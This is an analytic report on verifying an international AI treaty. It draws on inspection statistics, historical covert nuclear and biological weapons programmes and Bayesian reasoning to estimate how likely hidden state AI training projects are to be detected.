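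These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site will recognise the violation. If inspectors recognise it only half the time, the 10% chance of detecting a single violating site falls to 5%. Repeating the visits helps if the violation continues. If inspectors make a new random selection of sites each year, their chance of visiting the single violating site at least once in five years is also 41%. For a 90% chance of visiting a violating site within one year, they would have to visit 450 sites if one was in violation, or 184 if five were.

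The same calculation applies inside a building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, which would reveal fewer trade secrets. If someone had tampered with one rack out of 500, a random check of 50 racks would again have a 10% chance of including it.

Intelligence can raise these odds considerably. Suppose an agency gives the inspectors a list of 20 suspicious sites, and the one violating site has a 50% chance of being among them. The inspectors visit all 20 and choose their other 30 visits at random from the remaining 480 sites. Their chance of reaching the violating site is

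*0.5 + 0.5 × 30/480 ≈ 53%*

That is five times better than random choice, with the same number of visits. A weaker list, with a 20% chance of including the site, would still give a 25% chance. If the state had planted false clues so that the list never included the violating site, the random visits would still give a chance of about 6%. Keeping some visits random therefore limits the damage from bad intelligence.

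These calculations do not apply to a site that the state has left off its list. Inspectors could visit all 500 declared sites every year and still have no chance of visiting an undeclared one. They might find that chips were missing from a declared hall, but they would still need to find out where the chips went and get permission to enter that place.

### Inspecting a place that the state has not declared

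A challenge inspection is one that a state demands because it suspects another state of a violation. The best-known rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The suspected state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors enter the country, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. It may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers.

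These rules would need changes to work in an AI agreement. In five days, a state would struggle to remove a large cluster with its cooling and power equipment, but it could erase the records of what the chips had been doing. If it could also log off the computers, inspectors might find the chips but learn nothing about how they had been used. They would still have found a violation if the agreement required states to declare every large cluster and the state had not declared this one.

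Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They say that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect's patron is a great power, which may help to explain why no member of the convention has ever demanded one. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The trigger would use grid data, chip-export data and information from cloud companies. This could help detect an undeclared site that drew power from the public grid, but not one that generated its own power and ran chips missing from the records.

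Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time, while treaties with many members use inspectors from an international organisation 47.4% of the time. These organisations rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The comparison supports an international inspectorate for a global AI treaty, but mutual inspection would be a more natural fit for an agreement between only the United States and China. An analyst cannot take a detection probability from the database, because it records what treaties provided for and not how often inspectors caught violators.

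A ban on concealment in an AI agreement would be especially useful against a hidden project, because a state that disguised a data centre would violate the agreement even before anyone proved what the machines inside were doing. All seven concealment bans in the database come from bilateral treaties, as do all ten clauses that protect satellites and other national technical means from interference.

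When a state refuses or delays an inspection, the verifier has to decide how to interpret it. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state does not cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Refusal would be very suspicious at an ordinary warehouse, because the owner has little reason to keep inspectors out. Baker and colleagues still class inspections of suspected sites as a supplement to the six layers, because someone has to find the site first, and a well-hidden one may never attract suspicion.

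Military sites are the hardest case because bases without a hidden cluster may also refuse inspections. If nine in ten bases with a cluster and six in ten without one would turn inspectors away, a refusal would be only one and a half times as likely at a base with a cluster. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work, and consider the conflict between openness and security the central political problem for some agreements. The draft treaty would let inspectors use different methods at sites important to national security, but if those methods were weaker, a state would have a good reason to put its project on a base. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If a state had agreed to this, inspectors could learn something from a base's substation and cooling plant without entering its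 operations rooms, since few lawful activities there would need 10 megawatts of continuous power.

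## What concealed weapons programmes show about detection rates

Nobody has yet had to find a hidden AI project that broke a treaty, so any detection rate for one is an extrapolation. The closest evidence comes from states that developed nuclear or biological weapons in secret. Enough is known about those programmes to say roughly how long they lasted, who first suspected them and what gave them away. There is also a well-documented false alarm from 2002 and 2003, when American and British intelligence described weapons programmes in Iraq that no longer existed.

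### Eight programmes that came to light

Six of the eight cases below involve states that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which they promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards. The dates are approximate. Agencies seldom disclose when they first suspected a programme, so in several cases suspicion may have begun earlier than the date given. Confirmation here means an admission, or evidence that outsiders could check.

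| Programme | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | What exposed it | Inspection rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | About 1982 | By 1990, for one method only | 1991 | Inspections after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War | Comprehensive safeguards |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1973, when a large expansion began | 1979, after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk | 1992 | Defectors, then President Yeltsin's admission | A treaty ban from 1975, without inspections |
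| South Africa, nuclear weapons | About 1974 | 1977, from satellite photographs of a test site | 1993 | The president's announcement, after the state had dismantled its bombs | None on the weapons work; outside the NPT until 1991 |
| Libya, uranium enrichment | About 1995 | By 2000 | 2003 | Intelligence on its supplier, a seized shipment, then an admission | Comprehensive safeguards |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | About 2001 | By 2002 | 2003 | An opposition group, and perhaps an earlier American tip | Comprehensive safeguards |
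| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | By 2009 | 2009 | Western intelligence | Comprehensive safeguards |
| North Korea, uranium enrichment | About 1998 | By 2002 | 2010 | Intelligence, then a tour for visiting American scientists | Comprehensive safeguards, with inspectors at plutonium sites until 2002 |
| Syria, nuclear reactor | About 2001 | By 2007 | 2011 | Israeli intelligence | Comprehensive safeguards |

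Four of the eight programmes ran for at least five years before anyone is known to have suspected them, and four ran for ten years or more before they were confirmed. Routine inspections of declared sites exposed none of them. In the six NPT cases, the declarations that inspectors were checking left out the relevant work.

British intelligence discovered Libya's nuclear weapons programme by following its supplier. Libya bought centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, from a network run by A. Q. Khan, who had directed Pakistan's nuclear programme. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler review, describes occasional clues during the 1990s that Khan was discussing sales. By April 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees assessments for British ministers, was reporting deliveries to a customer that it thought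 was Libya. British officials then held back for about three years to learn more about the network, so part of the delay between suspicion and proof was deliberate. In October 2003 British intelligence and its partners diverted to Italy a ship carrying centrifuge parts, and in December Libya gave up the programme.

How long detection took also depends on the date it is measured from. Confirmation of Natanz came about two years after construction began, but 18 years after Iran started working on centrifuges in secret in 1985. One of Khan's associates told Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuge units to Iran in the mid-1990s for about $3 million in cash.

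An agency can also be right that a programme exists but wrong about most of what is in it. In September 1990 the JIC assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges, and judged that it would need at least three years before it could make material for a bomb and another year to make enough for one. After the war, inspectors learned that Iraq had explored four methods and had made the most progress with one that separates uranium with magnets. The JIC then concluded that Iraq could have had a weapon by 1993, at least two years earlier than it had thought.

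American agencies made a larger error. They had expected no Iraqi weapon until the late 1990s, according to the Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of a presidential inquiry into American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Iraq counts as a detection rather than a miss only if knowing that the programme existed is enough. The same problem would arise if an agency knew of a secret AI cluster but thought it was a tenth of its real size.

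### The Iraqi programmes that did not exist

The surprise of 1991 influenced how analysts viewed Iraq for the next twelve years. Butler's committee examined several hundred Joint Intelligence Committee assessments and found that past underestimates had affected later judgements more than past overestimates had.

One of the errors began shortly before the 1991 war, when the JIC estimated Iraq's stock of chemical agent by multiplying its plants' capacity, 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year, by the two years since the end of the Iran–Iraq War. This gave 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes, on the assumption that the plants had run at full capacity throughout. The JIC explained the assumption at first, but after May 1991 it repeated such figures without the explanation. Butler's committee saw a risk that officials had then judged Iraq's declarations incomplete by comparing them with a worst-case estimate.

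Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes over the whole programme and had used roughly 2,650 of them against Iran. United Nations inspectors could not fully verify this, but if it was true, at most about 1,200 tonnes remained, a fifth of the lowest estimate. Overestimating how many chips a state has made would create the same problem, because an honest declaration would then appear to leave some out.

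In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected and claimed that Iraq had no chemical agent left. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) initially thought a large hidden stock unlikely. But the defection also led Iraq to admit that it had run an extensive biological weapons programme and had lied about the scale of its nuclear work. By June 1996 the JIC suspected that Iraq was still hiding biological weapons, although Butler's committee found no reliable new intelligence behind the change. Officials attributed the change to the defection, Iraq's refusal to cooperate, and records of production and destruction that inspectors could not reconcile.

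The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and good information became scarce. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal statement of their shared view. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. The agencies also judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one. The American commission concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as quoted by the Arms Control Association.

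The nuclear judgement relied mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The Robb-Silberman commission concluded that the analysts had made their theory almost impossible to disprove by treating even contradictory facts as evidence for it.

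Much of the rest came from a few informants. Nearly all the American information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had five main sources on Iraq, two of whom supplied most of the influential reports. Checks after the war cast doubt on a high proportion of the reporting. The American commission added that daily reports on one subject can look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

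When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, governments had a chance to notice the mistake. In just under four months the UN team carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Britain passed on leads about 19 sites, and inspectors examined nine of them at least in part. They found illegally imported missile engines at one and nuclear documents from 1991 at another, but no chemical or biological stockpile. The IAEA found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

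Neither ministers nor analysts formally reconsidered the intelligence. This surprised Butler's committee, which concluded that they had presumed the intelligence was right and had attributed the missing evidence to Iraqi concealment and weaknesses in the inspections. A great many reports of concealment supported that view. But over four-fifths of the informants' reports that most influenced the JIC on this subject came from two sources, and two-thirds came from one of them.

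Analysts in Washington reasoned in a similar way. They began to require evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons, and some took contrary information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding them. Searching loses most of its value if analysts treat both finding weapons and finding none as proof of a programme. Concealment is a reasonable explanation for an empty search only to the extent that the search was likely to miss a real programme. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, quantifies this.

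The original suspicion was understandable. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, privately believed that Iraq had kept prohibited items. The American commission blamed analysts for letting a hypothesis become a presumption and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It didn't blame them for the suspicion itself, or for failing to learn of decisions, known only to a handful of Saddam's advisers, to destroy weapons. Butler's committee concluded that Iraq intended to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions weakened, and was developing missiles with an illegally long range. Iraq was therefore breaking its obligations, so an analyst asked only whether it was complying could have been right for largely the wrong reasons.

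### Baker's count of missed violations

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked beyond the particular failures and successes these inquiries examined and surveyed the public record of nuclear verification as a whole. He later led the study of six verification layers described in the previous section. For the NPT, he took an existing list of states that had sought nuclear weapons, checked which safeguards each had accepted at the time, and used reports by the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, to see whether inspectors had noticed any violations. He counted missed violations but not false alarms, so the mistake of 2002 does not affect his results.

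Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while members of the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. Under the older, comprehensive safeguards, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea. But in North Korea, inspectors found on their first inspections that the state had separated more plutonium than it had declared. On this count, inspectors discovered one of the seven efforts through their own work, or about 14%. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to nearly 60%.

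The older safeguards were meant to protect material at declared sites, and Baker found no state that had tried to take a significant quantity from one, so it would be unfair to say the inspections failed. They may have deterred states from taking this material and left them with the slower option of building secret plants. No state acquired a nuclear weapon while it belonged to the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had one.

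Baker reports that the stronger system in use since the late 1990s, which adds the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure. Iran is the only country known to have tested it with a suspected weapons effort. IAEA inspectors took samples at three suspected sites there and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. This is encouraging, but a system that caught only half of all violations would still have a 50% chance of passing a single test.

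The IAEA has relied heavily on national intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear facilities. It has investigated such facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely through tips from those agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the war. Baker found no state where the IAEA's ordinary procedures were the main source of the discovery. An AI inspectorate without tips from intelligence agencies could therefore do considerably worse than the IAEA's record suggests.

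The two largest nuclear powers have provided few test cases for detection. Across the three treaties between Washington and Moscow that had extensive inspections, Baker found one allegation of a serious secret violation. Russia had been developing a banned intermediate-range missile for about five years when the United States accused it of doing so. Five years after the accusation, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, so Baker tentatively judges American monitoring to have been adequate. The missile was easier to detect because Russia had to fly it to test it, whereas an AI developer can test a model without taking it out of the building.

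Different studies cover errors in the other direction. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that preceded Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's 2014 article on the same subject, catalogues American failures to predict nuclear programmes. It finds that the United States overestimated the progress of some states and underestimated that of others. In *Weapons grade*, an article in the University of Chicago's magazine, Koch reports Montgomery's view that the mistake over Iraq fits a decades-long pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. Writing in Good Authority, a scholar who compared American, British and German intelligence files also describes errors of both kinds, from "overblown proliferation panic" to revelations that surprised everyone.

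A state's reactors and factories are easier to observe than its intentions, so agencies may overestimate a weapons programme by treating what the state could build as what it is building. But a record of overestimates doesn't provide a false alarm rate. An agency that expects a real programme to finish five years earlier than it does has overestimated it without raising a false alarm. To calculate the rate, researchers would need to list states with no programme and count how often agencies wrongly believed that one existed.

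### Programmes that nobody has found

The table includes only programmes that somebody discovered or a government admitted to. It omits any that are still secret, including those a state abandoned and never mentioned, so detection rates calculated from it are too high by an unknown amount. Five of the eight programmes listed (63%) came under suspicion within five years. If another four have stayed secret, the true rate is five out of twelve, or 42%. If another eight have, it is 31%.

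Butler's committee admitted that this affected its own work. It presented Khan, Libya, Iran and North Korea as more or less successes, but it had chosen these cases because it could discuss them in public, which was possible because intelligence had helped to expose them. It left out other countries to protect continuing operations. Some of those omissions may also be successes, since an agency that finds a programme early may keep quiet or privately persuade the state to stop. If four such successes were missing from the table, but no undiscovered programmes were, adding them would raise the share suspected within five years to nine out of twelve, or 75%. However, governments have reason to publicise their successes once their sources are safe, so successes should come to light more often than programmes nobody found.

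Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which depend on others knowing about the weapons. Also, of the ten states that have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. This is good evidence about finished nuclear arsenals but weak evidence about programmes that stopped early or about biological weapons. The Soviet Union had promised to have no biological weapons, so it had strong reason to keep its programme secret even after it succeeded.

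The other reason is that new leaders, or old ones with new interests, reveal what their states did. This happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. But states that have had no such change have not had the same occasion to disclose their programmes, and some secrets may survive even a revolution. After Yeltsin's admission in 1992, Russia still refused to let foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories.

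Nuclear tests are hard to hide, which should also limit the number of unknown programmes. An international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But South Africa built six bombs without testing any of them. Also, if confirmation commonly takes ten years or more, a programme that began in 2018 could still be secret without being unusually well hidden.

It seems likely that few states have built complete nuclear arsenals without anyone noticing. There is much less reason to believe this about abandoned research, biological weapons, or programmes less than ten years old. A hidden AI project is more like these than like a finished arsenal, because a state could benefit from it without telling anyone.

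### How far the comparison carries to AI

Baker studied the nuclear record for lessons about AI and is cautiously optimistic. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Researchers would need to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would need to set up an early, incomplete inspection system that they could strengthen quickly when they had the political will. All the strongest nuclear systems replaced weaker ones, so the older safeguards, with their many misses, are probably the better guide to the first years of an AI agreement.

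Most of the states in the table were also much weaker than those watching them. The Soviet Union is the exception. Its biological weapons programme lasted 16 years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. For a staff of 30,000, one such defector in 16 years is a rate of about 2 in a million per person per year, half the lowest rate Grimes derived from American secrets. Many of the staff probably did not know the programme's purpose, so the rate among those who did would be higher. Even so, an analyst assessing a great power with strong internal security should give this case more weight than Libya or Syria.

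**Civilian use of the same equipment** makes AI harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Butler's committee was impressed by British assessments of Iraq's nuclear work but found those of its chemical and biological work less sound. One reason was that chemical and biological weapons programmes can use the same materials as ordinary industry, which makes them easier to hide. AI chips are in everyday commercial use on a far larger scale. Much of the Soviet biological programme operated under Biopreparat, which also made civilian medicines. A forbidden training run in a commercial data centre would be more like that programme than like Iran's nuclear work at Natanz.

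**The lack of a lasting trace** is another disadvantage. Uranium particles can remain in a building long after a state has removed the equipment. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that a site in Syria had very likely been a reactor, four years after Israel destroyed it. A data centre stops giving off heat when its operator switches it off, and the building would not show what the chips had computed. If the state has removed the chips and wiped the logs, inspectors have to rely on witnesses and on records kept elsewhere. An AI inspectorate therefore has to reach a suspected site much sooner than the IAEA does.

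**Speed** may matter most. The median time from start to first suspicion in the table is about four and a half years. If the chance of suspicion were constant over time, it would be

*chance of suspicion within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/4.5)*

For a training run of 100 days, this gives a 4% chance of detection, and for one of 300 days, 12%. Adding two years to build the site and install the chips raises the 300-day figure to about 35%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the chance of detection is not constant in practice, the table omits undiscovered programmes, and today's analysts have better satellite images and software than those who watched Iraq in the 1980s. But they suggest that a method that eventually exposes nearly every nuclear programme could still be too slow for most training runs.

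**The concentrated chip supply** is the main advantage for detection. Butler's committee saw the value of following links between suppliers and buyers in all four of its success stories, because information about one led to the other. Khan's network had its own factory in Malaysia, associates in Dubai and customers in several countries, yet its links still exposed Libya's programme. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer factories than centrifuge parts do, which is a good reason to expect earlier detection than in the nuclear cases if a state has to import its chips.

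Tracking foreign purchases is less help against a state that makes its own equipment. Chinese factories already produce AI chips, so a secret Chinese project could get them from a supplier under the same government, without a middleman abroad. South Africa enriched its uranium with a process it had largely developed at home. Outsiders suspected the country of building bombs for sixteen years but had no proof until its president announced them.

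## Turning evidence, and the lack of it, into a probability

When a search for a hidden project finds nothing, the analyst still has to tell a government how likely it is that one exists. Bayes' rule gives this residual probability by combining how likely a project seemed before the search with how good the search was.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 states in the same position are running a hidden project. The prior, or the probability before the search, is 20%. A search with an 80% detection probability and no false alarms finds 160 of the 200 projects and misses 40. It also finds nothing in the 800 states that have no project. Of the 840 states where the search finds nothing, 40, or about 5%, have a project.

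With *p* for the prior, *d* for the detection probability and *f* for the false alarm rate, the same reasoning gives

*residual probability = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

When a search finds nothing, the probability that a project exists is a fraction. The numerator is the chance that a project exists and the search misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there is no project and the search raises no false alarm.

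The rule is easier to use with odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a project exists, divided by its probability if none does. For an empty search it is (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*), which is 0.2 in the example. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by 0.2 gives odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5% again. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks striking.

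A false alarm rate of 10% would raise the ratio only to 0.22 and the residual probability to 5.3%. False alarms therefore make little difference to the meaning of silence, though they matter a great deal when an alarm sounds. The prior matters much more:

| Prior | After a search with 50% detection | With 80% detection | With 95% detection | Detection needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 81% |
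| 20% | 11% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% | 99% |

Two analysts who agree that a search had an 80% chance of finding a hidden project can thus disagree about whether one exists after the search finds nothing, with one putting the probability at 1% and the other at 17%. Further argument about satellites won't resolve this, because they disagree about how likely the state was to have a hidden project before the search.

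The calculation also needs a project size. Suppose the 20% prior is 10% for a large project and 10% for a small one, and the search would find the large one 95% of the time and the small one 20% of the time. After an empty search, the chance of a large project is about 0.6% and the chance of a small one is 9%. Reporting only the total, 9.6%, would leave out that the search nearly ruled out a large project but barely changed the chance of a small one.

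### Where a prior on cheating can come from

No state has ever signed an agreement to limit AI and then broken it, so analysts have to borrow a prior from another field, most obviously nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, assume that about ten members of the NPT have the necessary technical knowledge and that each has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret weapons programme in any year, which gives a worldwide rate of 0.05 programmes a year. For one such state, the chance over ten years is about 5%.

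Four secret programmes uncovered since 1991 provide a check on the assumed rate. Four in 34 years is a little over 0.11 a year, and leaving out the two that began before 1991 reduces it to 0.06, which is close to the assumed rate. But this count includes only programmes that somebody found. If half of all secret programmes stay secret, the true rate is twice as high. The analyst then needs a detection probability both to set the prior and to interpret the search, so an error in it will affect the answer twice.

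The choice of comparison group matters just as much. By Baker's count, seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. That is about 4% of its roughly 190 members, but most members could never have built a bomb. If only 40 had the means to try, the share is 18%. Both figures cover half a century, and neither group contains many states like China or the United States, which had no reason to build nuclear weapons in secret because the treaty permits their arsenals.

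Analysts can also reason from motives, though the evidence for China is mixed. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in every area, is a top-priority project for the Communist Party. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sees little public evidence that the Chinese state treats an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures. He notes that China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and that many of them were reportedly unused. Even if Jamestown is right, a state that badly wants AGI may still keep an agreement if it believes its rival is doing the same. Analysts therefore need evidence about whether a state wants to break an agreement, and little such evidence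 can exist before the agreement does.

A state's willingness to cheat depends partly on whether it expects to be caught, so the prior depends on the detection probability. Suppose that the prior is 20% when monitoring has an 80% chance of detecting a hidden project, and that weaker monitoring, with a 50% chance, tempts more states to cheat and raises the prior to 30%. The probability that a hidden project exists after a search finds nothing then rises from about 5% to about 18%. If the prior had stayed at 20%, it would have risen only to about 11%.

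None of this gives a single defensible number. It is more honest to show the result for several priors, or to work backwards from a target probability to the prior it requires. For example, if a search with an 80% chance of detecting a hidden project finds nothing, the probability that one exists falls below 1% only if the prior was below about 4.8%. Readers can then judge whether a prior that low is reasonable for the state in question.

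### Why the methods cannot simply be multiplied

A search with an 80% chance of finding a project usually combines several weaker methods. If five methods each have a 50% chance of finding a project and they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the prior probability that a project exists was 20%, finding nothing with all five lowers it to about 0.8%.

Now suppose that one project in five has such strong secrecy that each method's chance falls to 10%. The probability of a miss is

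*0.8 × 0.5⁵ + 0.2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.14*

The residual probability rises to 3.5%, more than four times the first answer. Part of the rise is because the methods are now weaker, with an average detection chance of 42%. But five independent methods at 42% would miss only 6.6% of projects, so more than half of the 14% chance of a miss comes from the methods failing together. This is the common-cause failure described in earlier sections, with disguised buildings and silent insiders as examples.

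If five methods have found nothing, a project that exists is probably one with strong secrecy. In the example, such projects are a fifth of all projects but 83% of those the five methods miss. A sixth method of the same kind would therefore have only a 17% chance of finding the project, compared with 42% if it had been used first. Going from five methods to ten would reduce the share of missed projects from 14% to 7%. If the methods were independent, the share would fall to 0.1%.

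A method that the state's security service can't weaken is worth more than an extra method that it can. If one of the five methods keeps its 50% chance of detection even against strong secrecy, the share of hidden projects missed falls from 14% to 9%, while adding a sixth vulnerable method reduces it only to 12%. Counting chips at a foreign factory might qualify as such a method, because the suspected state doesn't keep the records, but interviewing that state's own engineers would not.

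The figure of one project in five is invented, and there is no good way to measure the true share, but an analyst can at least try several values. If only one project in twenty had strong secrecy, the five methods would miss about 6% of projects, still twice as many as if the methods were independent.

### Silence over several years

Time adds to a search in much the same way as more methods do. If a project faces a constant detection rate *r* each year, the chance that it is still undetected after *t* years is

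*chance of remaining hidden = exp(−rt)*

With a detection rate of 0.3 per year, about 41% of projects are still hidden after three years and 22% after five. If the prior probability that a hidden project exists is 20%, it falls to about 9% after three years without a discovery and 5% after five.

This assumes that the project began when the search did. A state could start one at any time, and five years without a detection are almost no evidence against a project that began last month. If an honest state has a yearly chance *s* of starting a project, and *s* is smaller than *r*, the residual probability settles in the long run at *s* ÷ *r*, and further years without a detection will not lower it. With the 0.5% that Allison and Herzog assume for one state and a detection rate *r* of 0.3, that long-run probability is about 1.7%. If the state is more tempted and *s* is 4%, it is about 13%.

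The detection rate is also uncertain, and using its average overstates the chance of detection. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1 per year. The average is 0.3, but 34% of projects are still hidden after five years, compared with 22% at a constant 0.3. By then, most of the easily detected projects have been found, so the average rate for those still hidden has fallen to about 0.15.

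The detection rate changes even for a single project. Construction is visible from above and involves many outsiders, while a finished site produces fewer signs. Later, a repair or a change of government may expose it. Technology also changes how easily states can hide projects and search for them. Allison and Herzog modeled this effect for nuclear weapons.

### A model of the race between hiding and finding

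Their model gives a score to technologies that help states to build weapons in secret, such as AI and 3D printing, and another to technologies that help others to find them, such as satellites and software that searches trade data. The gap between the scores determines the chance of detection:

*gap = hiding score − finding score*

*detection probability = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ [1 + exp(0.4 × gap)]*

(The paper prints this equation with two different signs, and only the form above fits its text.) Hiding starts at 20 points and finding at 50, because Allison and Herzog judge that detection has a clear lead today. Commercial demand pushes the hiding score up along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The finding score rises in steps, by 5 points after three years and 4 after seven, because governments have tended to improve detection in response to crises. Allison and Herzog cite the stronger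 inspection rules that followed the discovery of Iraq's programme as one example.

In the slowest of three scenarios, hiding technology at first doubles every 36 months. By the equation above, the chance of detection is still 90% after five and a half years but only 21% just before the upgrade in year seven. The upgrade raises it to 46%, but about seven months later it is back at 21%, so a constant rate would describe these changes poorly.

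To get from these chances to a risk, Allison and Herzog multiply the yearly rate of attempts, 0.05, by the chance that an attempt goes undetected, and add up the results over ten years. If *R* is the expected number of undetected attempts, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*R*). They also test a costly programme of early detection upgrades, and a variant in which the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold once hiding is far ahead:

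| Initial doubling time of hiding technology | Ordinary upgrades | Large early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large early upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk if methods of hiding improve slowly, but achieves little if they improve very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

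The scores don't measure anything an analyst could observe, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. Some of its results follow directly from the inputs. At 0.05 attempts a year and a detection probability that never falls below 10%, the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is at most 0.45, which means at most a 36% chance of one or more. The 33% in the fast scenario is close to that maximum, so it mostly reflects the assumed rate of attempts.

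The starting point is doubtful as well. Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the curve to match the IAEA's goal of about 90% detection, but with hiding 30 points behind, their equation gives a detection probability of more than 99.99% today. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that states have hidden enrichment plants and a reactor for years. They also write that raising the 10% minimum to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their equation gives a reduction of about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape detection falls only from 90% to 85%.

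For a hidden AI project, the most important simplification is that the model gives each attempt only one chance of being detected, when it begins, so a programme missed in its first year cannot be found in its fourth. An analyst could fix this by treating the changing detection probability as a yearly rate and following each project through its life. The hiding score should also include better algorithms, which reduce the number of chips a state has to hide, and a register of new chips would raise the finding score in one large step. The analyst would still need a source for these numbers.

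### Deception and claims that cannot fail

Evidence of innocence is weaker the more easily a guilty state could have produced it, so the detection probability in Bayes' rule has to allow for attempts to mislead the search. Suppose a government suspected of running a cluster in a warehouse invites foreign inspectors, who find the warehouse empty. An innocent state's warehouse would certainly be empty. A guilty state that chose the date of the visit might have emptied it 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of guilt to innocence is then 0.95, so the visit should hardly change anyone's mind. If the inspectors had chosen the date and arrived within hours, a guilty state might have had only a 20% chance of emptying the warehouse in time, and finding it empty would be good evidence of innocence.

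An empty search raises the probability of a project only if the search is more likely to find nothing when a project exists than when none does. This can happen when normal activity stops, as when AI researchers suddenly quit publishing, but not when a satellite photographs an empty field. Analysts who worry about deception can go too far and treat the absence of evidence as a sign of concealment, as some did over Iraq in 2002.

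Under Bayes' rule, if finding a project would raise an analyst's suspicion, finding nothing has to lower it at least slightly. In the first example, the search had a 16% chance of finding a project, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 84% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 4.8%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 20%. If the search was so weak that it would have missed any project, finding nothing should not change the probability.

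### The case of Beijing Military City

Published speculation about a site near Beijing shows how difficult it is to turn evidence into a probability. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a huge military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of the city. Taiwan News, relaying the report, said the site covered 1,500 acres (about 6 square kilometres) and that construction probably began in mid-2024. Renny Babiarz, a former American imagery analyst, saw several possible underground facilities joined by possible passageways, but said a fuller assessment needed more data. Signs at the site warned against drones and photography, and guards refused to discuss the project.

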